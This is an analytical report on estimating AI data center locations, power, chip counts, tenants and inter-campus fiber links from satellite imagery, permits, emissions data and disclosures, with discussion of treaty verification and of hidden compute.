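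Access to permits also varies. Some local governments put everything online while others publish little, and the rules differ even more between countries. Without documents, researchers can still follow construction in overhead images, but they have little evidence of what will be built next. Images taken before the roof goes on can give some hints about the interior. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that exposed foundations may show how many rows of equipment the finished hall will hold.

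China is the largest gap in coverage. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. When Epoch AI's database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to what researchers can verify from open sources. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the Chinese one includes projects that were only announced and may include many small sites. Still, the difference is much too large to treat Epoch AI's list as showing where AI computing is located.

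The method works in China when there is a good lead. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began in three zones after an official ceremony. By August 2026, three of its buildings appeared to be operating. For a fourth, the researchers found a local government announcement that the developer had completed an acceptance filing in September. They took this to mean that the structure was finished and added three months for installing the servers to estimate an opening date of December 22, 2026. The announcement served much the same purpose as an American permit.

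Ownership is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives a dated timeline and a power estimate for another large site in Inner Mongolia, but lists ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek plans a data center of about one gigawatt in the same region and could begin partial operations there in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek had not confirmed the report.

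### Telling AI from other computing

A confirmed data center may not be an AI data center. A thermal satellite image can show that a site is busy, but not what it is computing. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells these images, released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Texas, showing its cooling systems, substations and other equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Some of these mines draw up to 500 megawatts, as much as a large AI campus, and like AI campuses they draw power steadily day and night.

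A single campus can handle both AI and other computing. According to datacenterrichness, SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's sites around Columbus have more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, of which only about 500 megawatts is for AI.

The amount of cooling can help distinguish AI data centers from others. At Horinger, Epoch AI counts only the two of three zones that have the cooling capacity it expects for AI work. This method works because AI chips concentrate so much power in a small space, and it should work best for new buildings full of the latest chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some powerful chips can run on air cooling, and they expect that a government trying to hide an AI site could disguise the difference fairly easily.

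*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) tries to identify which data centers do AI work using machine learning. A site with no public evidence of AI work may still do it, so the study treats such sites as unlabeled rather than as negative examples, a technique called positive-unlabeled learning. The model is trained on sites with known AI hardware or workloads and is used to find others with similar power capacity, size, cooling and equipment density. Some of these characteristics, such as how much power each rack uses, can't be seen from outside, so the method probably works best for facilities that their owners have already described in some detail.

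### Searching for sites that nobody has declared

Researchers who study possible AI treaties face a harder version of the problem, because a treaty that limited AI training would need some way to find data centers that a government had deliberately hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding them as one of the main goals of verification, alongside checking what happens at declared data centers.

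Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from an automated classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

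A limit near this size has a physical basis, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI facility fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have them, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

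The 10-megawatt threshold is still rough. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that it rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A perfect detection rate also does not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in a nationwide search. Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than knowing which image to look at. This may be why Epoch AI, which depends heavily on leads, finds that its coverage starts to decline below 100 megawatts rather than below 10.

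Even with a complete list of large data centers, inspectors would have to work out which ones were AI sites. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Electricity records could narrow the search, but they require a utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a data center is unlikely to allow.

Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they do not rule it out. They also estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million. A hidden cluster could then be no larger than that, but this limit is not very reassuring,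 because a site with a million H100-equivalents would be about as large as Stargate Abilene.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider whether such a site could be hidden on the seabed. They find that a cable could deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that seawater could cool them. Maintenance would be much harder than on land. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians on land can reseat a cable or swap a faulty part, but current underwater designs have to come to the surface for repairs.

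Heat from a working underwater data center would probably be undetectable from above except in calm, shallow water. Construction would be easier to notice because it would require large steel pressure vessels from a small number of shipyards and power cables that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely hide a data center underground or disguise it as another industrial site.

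A government determined to break an agreement could also divide its computing among many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a case in which 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each train one model together. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes and too little for satellites to detect reliably. The two expect this kind of training to become practical, and think such a government could afford it even if it raised costs by 30%. The sites would have to exchange data during training, so searching for hidden computing would partly mean searching for the links between them.

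Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, while hundreds of data centers are large enough to matter. Some of those data centers run classified government systems that no country would readily open to foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction. Baker and colleagues similarly treat satellite images and open-source research as supplements to stronger methods, including devices attached to the chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers.

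## 2025 to 2026: estimating a campus's power, chips and tenant

After finding a campus, researchers can estimate its computing capacity from its cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site whose computers draw more power needs more cooling. Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment, estimates the number of chips from the IT power, and then converts that number to H100-equivalents. Photographs matter most in the first step, and the later steps depend heavily on which chips the researchers think are inside.

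### From cooling equipment to power

Epoch AI built statistical models of cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, counts the units and their fans, and measures how large they are. The model for that type of unit then estimates how much heat each one can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

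The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of total power capacity to IT power, to get the site's total power. Unless it has better information, it assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

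One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit for the site makes it possible to check this figure, because it states how much water the towers can handle: 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

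144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit confirms only the capacity of the cooling towers. Epoch AI assumes that cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power could be anywhere from 175 to 210 megawatts. It would be lower still if Google had installed more cooling than it needs.

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates nearly matched both. In other cases it compared the estimate with a different figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before tuning. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's capacity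 could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that an image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning, and treats the results as approximations of capacity rather than measurements of energy use. For xAI's first Colossus site, it reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts. The published figure falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence of accuracy.

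An analyst who misidentifies the type of cooling can be much further off. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Wisconsin data center, it got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, but the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Evaporating water in a cooling tower carries away much more heat than blowing air over a coil, so the model greatly overestimated each fan's cooling capacity. The researchers recognized that 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error.

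For this reason, Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where it can. Estimates from its six sources for the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene range from 139 to 190 megawatts. The researchers chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy figure, well below the middle of the range. The choice is reasonable, but the published number partly reflects a judgment about which sources to believe.

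All these figures describe the most power a site can draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### From power to chips

If a company has disclosed how many chips a site has, Epoch AI can calculate the IT power from that number, and it trusts the result more than an estimate from cooling equipment. Usually the chip count is unknown, so the researchers have to work in the other direction:

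number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia system.

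Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1,200 watts each. With the combined factor of 1.74, each chip accounts for 2,088 watts:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

If the estimate of IT power is off by a factor of 1.4, the number of chips could be as low as 34,000 or as high as 67,000, even if everything else is right.

To convert these chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the maximum speed on the chip's data sheet, then divides by the speed of an H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. If each of the site's 48,000 chips were as fast as a B200 or B300, together they would equal about 120,000 H100s.

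The speeds are for calculations with 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. A site that answers users' requests is more likely to use a smaller format, such as 4-bit integers. Using the standard measure therefore means assuming that a site is mainly used for training, even if nobody knows whether that is true.

To estimate a site's chip type, the researchers usually start with its owner and opening date. They estimate which chips each company has bought over time and allow three months between sale and installation. For example, they assign B200s to a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips to a Google site that opened in early 2026. This method could easily become circular, because some chip ownership estimates come from Epoch AI's data center estimates. The researchers say they use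 only the parts of the ownership data that don't rely on those data center estimates.

Even a disclosed chip count can be misread. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and its GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 of those GPUs. Epoch AI has found that when people in the industry report "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips," they usually mean 50,000 individual GPUs. A reader who thought they meant superchips would count twice as many GPUs.

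In June 2026, Epoch AI gave separate error figures for computing capacity. For sites that have held or are expected to take the capacity record, it expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity and within three months of the true opening date. For other sites, it uses a factor of 1.5 and six months, because less public information is often available and its researchers have spent less time on them. The estimates for the largest sites also benefit from disclosures, such as the types and numbers of chips that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, published for both of its Colossus sites.

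### Is the site running?

Moving fans and water vapor are signs that a site is running, but its heat would be more direct evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that thermal images might reveal a working data center because its chips run constantly and could keep its temperature within a narrow range all day.

Most of the claims for this method come from companies that sell the images. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors proof that a site has started operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu's images have a resolution of 3.5 meters, enough to pick out individual parts of an electrical yard. But the article's example is again the Texas bitcoin mine, which *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes as consuming 700 megawatts. An image of a huge site already known to be running does not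 show how well the method would date the opening of a new one.

SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* offers a better example, although SynMax also sells the service, at $1,000 per flight. The company flew a drone with a thermal camera over a Texas campus with seven planned units of 52 megawatts each. On January 21, 2026, it found that one unit was running, although another company's database still listed it as under construction, with a start date of February 28. Two other units looked finished but were not yet operating, and comparing them with the running unit makes the result more convincing. But the flight could only show that the unit was running by January 21, so it can't settle whether SynMax was right to forecast earlier that the unit would most likely come online in July 2025.

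Independent tests of thermal imaging on data centers are scarce. Friedland (2025) explored using free thermal images from Landsat 8, a US government satellite, at one data center in Atlanta. Landsat's thermal sensor has a resolution of about 100 meters, so a large building covers only a few pixels and a row of chillers may not stand out from a hot roof. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

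Infrared imaging has been tested more thoroughly in nuclear monitoring. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, compared monthly Landsat images of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear center from January 2022 to March 2024 with known activity there. It warned against relying too much on infrared images to judge whether the center's main facilities were operating. A large AI campus should be easier to judge because it gives off much more heat, but this needs to be checked against known opening dates, preferably by someone who doesn't sell the images.

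Air pollution measurements provide good independent evidence that one AI campus, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, is operating. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas turbines that power the campus, using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the continental United States every hour. Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so the plume from one power plant can be too faint to see in a single image. The team rotated the images to line up the wind directions, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution that Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived.

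Gauld and colleagues tested the method on seven power plants that continuously monitor their own emissions. It underestimated those emissions by an average factor of 1.78, so the team corrected its Colossus 2 estimates accordingly. The first plume appeared in December 2025, when the site emitted about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per hour, give or take 220. From March until mid-August 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms per hour, give or take 165. An older power plant nearby emitted only about 20 kilograms per hour, and the wind had not changed enough to explain the increase.

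Emissions rose later than the number of installed turbines, which suggests that SpaceXAI was not running all of them at first. Counting turbines in photographs alone would have overestimated the power in use. But the emissions can't easily be converted into megawatts, because that requires knowing how much each turbine emits per kilowatt-hour. Gauld and colleagues estimated that figure by dividing emissions by the turbines' installed capacity, so using it to calculate the load would be circular.

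The method also worked because the turbines emitted a lot of nitrogen oxides. In late July 2026, only 14 of the 69 had the catalytic equipment that removes most of them. If the company had met the limits in its permit for 41 permanent turbines, total emissions would have been about 47 kilograms per hour, too little for the team to detect. A campus that gets all its electricity from the grid would have no such plume.

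### Huawei's Horinger campus

Outsiders had far fewer documents for Huawei's Horinger campus than for a site like Abilene. In the two zones with enough cooling for AI work, Cottier and Bye found four buildings that appeared complete, with a combined IT power of 286 megawatts according to the cooling model.

Epoch AI's database puts the campus at only 170 megawatts, partly because the fourth building is not yet running. Epoch AI also appears to multiply each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development district, the Horinger New Area. This would reduce the 286 megawatts to about 217, almost exactly what the database projects for all four buildings. The adjustment is sensible, but Huawei's AI buildings could be much fuller or emptier than the district average, and images of the roofs would look the same either way.

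The type of chip was easier to guess than usual, since Huawei makes its own. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Counting each 910C as around 0.76 H100-equivalents, they put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

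As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the result with their estimate that Huawei had sold roughly 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the largest AI sites in China. The comparison would have exposed a very large overestimate, but a share of 5% or 20% might have seemed plausible too.

For a building still under construction, Epoch AI could start from the chips, because a report said it would have room for 100,000 accelerators and use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumed a particular chip model based on the expected opening date, applied the 76% occupancy rate and projected that the building would open in February 2028.

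The table compares Horinger with four American campuses, using Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates. The last column shows how much the type of chip matters.

| Campus | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 124,000 |
| Microsoft, near Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 121,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 118,000 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 79,000 |
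| Huawei, Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 48,000 |

Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity. Someone who correctly estimated Horinger's power but assumed it had recent Nvidia chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5, and better images would not correct this. The error is larger than Epoch AI expects in most of its power estimates. The problem would be worse at a Chinese site whose owner buys from several chipmakers.

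Estimates of China's total data center capacity vary much more. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published figures differed by a factor of 15. Their own count, for SemiAnalysis, is more than 24 gigawatts, including data centers that do no AI work.

### Who rents the capacity

Estimating a site's computing capacity is easier than identifying who uses it. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from larger companies under arrangements that, according to Epoch AI, are often secret.

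Start Campus runs the Sines campus in Portugal, and Epoch AI lists Nscale as the owner of the computing equipment and Microsoft as its user. A permit might name Start Campus, and a photograph might help identify it if the building has a recognizable design, but neither is likely to identify Microsoft.

The best evidence of a campus's tenant usually comes from company announcements. OpenAI and Oracle announced their partnership at Abilene, so researchers didn't have to infer the tenant from the building. Such statements are reliable on who the tenant is, because the other party could easily contradict a false claim. They are less reliable on how much of the site the tenant will use and when, since companies often announce capacity years before they build it.

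A contract can settle more of the details, but outsiders seldom see one in full. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose contracts that are important to their business, so a landlord or cloud company may reveal a large customer in a securities filing even when the customer has said nothing. But the filing may omit the customer's name, or give the contract's total value without listing the buildings covered.

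These disclosures are much less useful in China. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the largest tenant of Chinese data centers does not file a 10-K annual report and several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange. Most of the primary sources are also in Chinese, so fewer foreign researchers can use them.

Epoch AI's June 2026 table of large sites lists neither an owner nor a user for six of them. All six are projects of companies that build data centers and lease them to others. One is QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. Epoch AI could not name the company that would use it, but expected it to have 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, more than any other site in the world at that time.

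A list of a site's users doesn't show how they divide its computing capacity. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Without knowing their shares, an outsider estimating Anthropic's total capacity could count almost none or almost all of the site's 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty about the site's size.

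Tenants can also change, and a new one can take over running servers without any change to the roof. The June table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 for every date back to August 2024, when xAI had just opened the site for its own use. The table evidently applies the current user to earlier dates, so those entries are not evidence that Anthropic was there from the start.

### Training, serving or experimenting

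The tenant's use of the chips is even harder to establish. Epoch AI notes that companies may use AI data centers to run experiments or to train or deploy models. The same chips can do all three, with the same cooling equipment and substations outside, so analysts cannot distinguish these uses in satellite images.

A continuous record of electricity use might offer some clues about whether a campus is serving users or training models. User demand rises and falls over the day, while a long training run can draw power fairly steadily. But a company can fill the quiet hours with experiments or training, which would hide the difference. Occasional satellite images would not show the daily pattern.

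Outsiders therefore tend to learn how a site is used from people with inside knowledge. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its data center in Inner Mongolia. According to people familiar with the matter, DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to use them for training. An analyst who saw only a gigawatt-scale construction project by a leading AI developer could easily have assumed they were for training. The plan could still change before the chips arrive, and it covers only part of the site's eventual capacity.

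Even if a company says it trains models at a site, the chips there may not all be training the same model. Epoch AI cautions that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, because the owner may divide a site among several jobs even if all the servers are on one network. A cluster can also span several campuses, though Epoch AI described this in June 2026 as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

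## 2024 to 2026: what is known about the links between AI campuses

Some companies have started to build networks that would let distant campuses train one model together, mainly because a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. Microsoft put its second big training site in Atlanta, far from the first in Wisconsin, because the supply of land and power forced it to spread the work.

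Once companies can train one model across several campuses, a list of buildings no longer shows how large a training run could be. Two 500-megawatt campuses joined by a fast enough link could do roughly the work of a one-gigawatt campus, but satellite images would look the same with or without the link.

### How much bandwidth training needs

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates what it would take to run one training job across 23 sites in the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts of power in total and 4,800 kilometers of fiber connecting them. Each site would keep its own copy of the model and process part of every batch of training data. The sites would combine their results before starting the next batch.

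The example uses a model with 72 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew had 2 trillion. A batch takes about 5 seconds to process, and Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds for the exchange, so that the network slows training by no more than 5%. This requires 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second in each direction between neighboring sites. If each parameter takes 16 bits, sending the results for the whole model takes

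(72 × 10¹² × 16 bits) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) ≈ 0.19 seconds

The signal's journey through the fiber adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 220.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. Epoch AI assumes equipment that sends 64 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second each through one pair of fiber strands. At that rate, about 120 pairs would be enough, and their 240 strands would fit in a single 432-strand cable. The whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, so it would be hard to notice in a company's total spending.

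This case is deliberately demanding, and methods that exchange results less often would need less capacity. Nvidia tried a similar approach on a smaller scale, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

### What SemiAnalysis inferred in 2024

Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a SemiAnalysis report, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train large models at several campuses. The report appeared more than a year before Microsoft announced its network. Some of the report's details can now be checked against later events.

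SemiAnalysis identified two regions where Google's campuses were close enough to work together. In Iowa and Nebraska, three sites stood about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away, and SemiAnalysis expected them to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Around Columbus, Ohio, it expected three campuses to reach a gigawatt in total by the end of 2025. It supported the sizes and distances with satellite images and its own database. It also reported that Google was upgrading the Iowa and Nebraska sites with high-bandwidth fiber, but satellite images can't confirm this.

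Later evidence supports the general claim about Google better than the claims about particular places. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, had already said that the company trained the first Gemini at multiple sites. Neither account names the sites. Google did reach a gigawatt around Columbus, but SemiAnalysis later estimated that only about half of it was for AI. Treating the whole region as one training cluster would therefore overstate the cluster's size about twofold, even if Google had connected every building.

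The inference about Microsoft was broadly correct. Patel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses and run training jobs across the country. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a network built for that purpose.

SemiAnalysis's forecast that Microsoft and OpenAI would have the first multi-gigawatt system has held up less well. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, also for SemiAnalysis, report that Microsoft instead paused more than 3.5 gigawatts of planned capacity. OpenAI's first $100 billion Stargate contract went to Oracle, for the campus in Abilene. Ontiveros et al. attribute this partly to slow construction in Wisconsin, where the first phase was still not operating more than two years after work began.

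In 2024, SemiAnalysis considered 5 petabits per second a reasonable assumption for the near-future capacity of links between campuses in one region, and 1 petabit per second for links between regions. The figures published since then are lower.

### What Microsoft has disclosed

Microsoft has disclosed more about its links than most companies have about theirs. Its dedicated network, which it calls the AI WAN (wide area network), connects its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites to each other and to older AI supercomputers. Microsoft plans to add other sites under construction around the country.

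Scott Guthrie, Microsoft's head of cloud and AI, described the planned links during a tour of the Atlanta site with chief executive Satya Nadella, in podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. He said that a second building under construction nearby would join the same "one petabit network," and that the AI WAN would then connect both buildings to the Milwaukee area, where Microsoft was building several more.

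One petabit per second is a fifth of what SemiAnalysis assumed in 2024 for links within a region. Ontiveros and colleagues give the long-distance network's planned capacity as over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits. Guthrie had put it at up to 400 terabits in a conference keynote in May 2025. Both numbers may be for the whole network, so the capacity between Atlanta and Wisconsin could be smaller.

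Even 300 terabits per second would be useful for training a model with 2 trillion parameters. Exchanging results would take about 0.11 seconds, plus at least 11 milliseconds for a round trip between the sites, which are 700 miles apart. For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, the exchange would take nearly 4 seconds, far too long for its 5-second batches. The reported capacity therefore fits Microsoft's stated purpose for the network, although this doesn't prove that Microsoft has used it that way.

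The announcements are less clear about whether the two sites were already training together. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that they were directly connected, while SemiAnalysis wrote the same day that the first phase in Wisconsin was not yet operating. Both statements can be true, since a company can finish a fiber link before it has working chips at both ends. But a reader could easily take "connected" to mean a joint training run was under way.

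Microsoft's executives also describe the network's purpose in different ways. Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure, describes a network of sites supporting "one complex job." In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella agrees that the goal is to combine sites for large training jobs, but adds that Microsoft will also use the capacity to generate data and run finished models for users. A confirmed link between two training sites may therefore often carry traffic for work other than training.

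Epoch AI's database lists the Atlanta site under a project called "Microsoft AI WAN" and names OpenAI and Microsoft as its likely users. Company disclosures are the only cited evidence that could show the site belongs to a larger network, so the entry does not independently confirm the link.

During the tour, Microsoft's Guthrie declined to say how many sections the building had or how many racks were in each. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who was also there, said he would start counting. The route of a cable that leaves the building underground is harder for a visitor to check than the number of racks.

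### What 120,000 fiber miles can mean

The most widely repeated number about Microsoft's network is the 120,000 fiber miles that Microsoft added across the US in one year. It sounds like a measure of how far the network reaches, but it counts every strand separately, and Microsoft has not said how many strands it has on each route. The distance on the ground is

route miles = fiber miles ÷ strands per route

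| Strands on each route | Route miles covered by 120,000 fiber miles |
|---|---|
| 12 | 10,000 |
| 144 | 833 |
| 432 | 278 |
| 1,875 | 64 |

With a 432-strand cable, the fiber would run out less than halfway from Atlanta to Wisconsin. A 144-strand cable would reach Wisconsin with 133 miles to spare for bends in the route. With 12 strands per route, Microsoft could cross the country more than three times. The last row uses the average for a construction program that Zayo announced in 2026. At that average, the fiber would cover only 64 miles.

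The Atlanta–Wisconsin link may account for very little of the 120,000 fiber miles of new fiber. With the equipment in Epoch AI's example, 300 terabits per second would need six fiber pairs, or 12 strands. Over 700 miles, that comes to 8,400 fiber miles, or 7% of the total. The link could also use none of the new fiber, since part of the network runs on older strands.

Microsoft also says the 120,000 miles increased its overall mileage by more than 25% in one year, which gives a rough upper limit on the total. If all of those miles were new, Microsoft had less than 480,000 fiber miles before the increase and less than 600,000 after it. Zayo reported 19.9 million fiber miles in April 2026, more than 30 times as many. Microsoft does not make clear whether "overall mileage" refers to the AI network or to all its fiber.

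Some press coverage applied the cable mileage of a national network to a single building. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025) reported that Microsoft had installed more than 120,000 miles of cable "at the facility" to connect its GPUs. The mistake is understandable, since Nadella says the building has about five million network connections.

### What other companies have said

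Other AI companies have been less specific about links. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, but separate clusters can be in neighboring buildings or in different states. The power and chip figures that companies have published for Abilene and the Colossus sites don't show whether any of those campuses has a training link to another.

GeekWire compares Microsoft's approach to Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana, which has seven data center buildings on more than 1,200 acres. The buildings are close enough for Amazon to connect them with cable on its own land, so the project is not evidence of a long-distance training link.

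Much of the remaining information comes from the carriers that sell fiber to these companies. Carriers have a reason to publicize large contracts, which impress investors, but their customers may not want the details published, so announcements tend to name the customer or the route but seldom both.

### Lumen's private networks

Lumen usually names its customers. It sells private networks as Private Connectivity Fabric, and by November 2024 the buyers included Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google, according to Munroe (2024), an analyst at the research firm IDC. These contracts show that the largest cloud companies buy a good deal from carriers, although SemiAnalysis had written in September 2024 that they preferred to build their own networks.

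The contracts differ in what they provide. Fierce Network's *Network is the new scarce resource and that’s good news for Lumen* reported that Microsoft had hired Lumen for private fiber between its data centers. Google's contract includes dedicated fiber. Meta's includes dedicated access to existing fiber routes, according to Fierce Network's *Lumen and Meta partner to drive AI network expansion*, so that part may not have required digging.

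Lumen (2026) announced in February that Anthropic had chosen it to build a "high-capacity, purpose-built network" in North America. According to Fox Business' *Lumen CEO explains partnership with Anthropic for AI services* (2026), Lumen's chief executive, Kate Johnson, described how the company connects Anthropic's data centers. This fits SemiAnalysis's 2024 claim that Anthropic planned to train at several campuses. But Lumen's announcement doesn't specify whether the network is for training, moving data or serving users, or which sites it connects.

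By early November 2026, Lumen had signed more than $13.5 billion in private fiber contracts, including $700 million in the third quarter (Narcisi, 2026, *Lumen CEO*). The total shows strong demand, but it covers several customers and can't be converted into a number of links.

Lumen had 17 million fiber miles between cities at the end of 2025 and plans to have 47 million by the end of 2028. As with Microsoft's mileage, these totals don't show how many new routes are planned, because Lumen could reach 47 million by adding strands along its existing routes.

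Several users can also share one construction project. Neenan (2026), in *AI Buildout Worsening Supply Costs, Permit Worries, ISPs Say*, reported that Lumen was laying fiber for regional broadband networks next to strands that large cloud companies had reserved. A permit for such work might name only Lumen.

### Zayo's routes and Nvidia

Zayo has been more open about where it is building. In April 2026, it announced that an unnamed "leading global AI infrastructure partner" had become the main customer for a program of 8,000 route miles. About 3,000 of those miles are on six new long-distance routes, and more than 5,000 are overbuilds, which add fiber along its existing routes.

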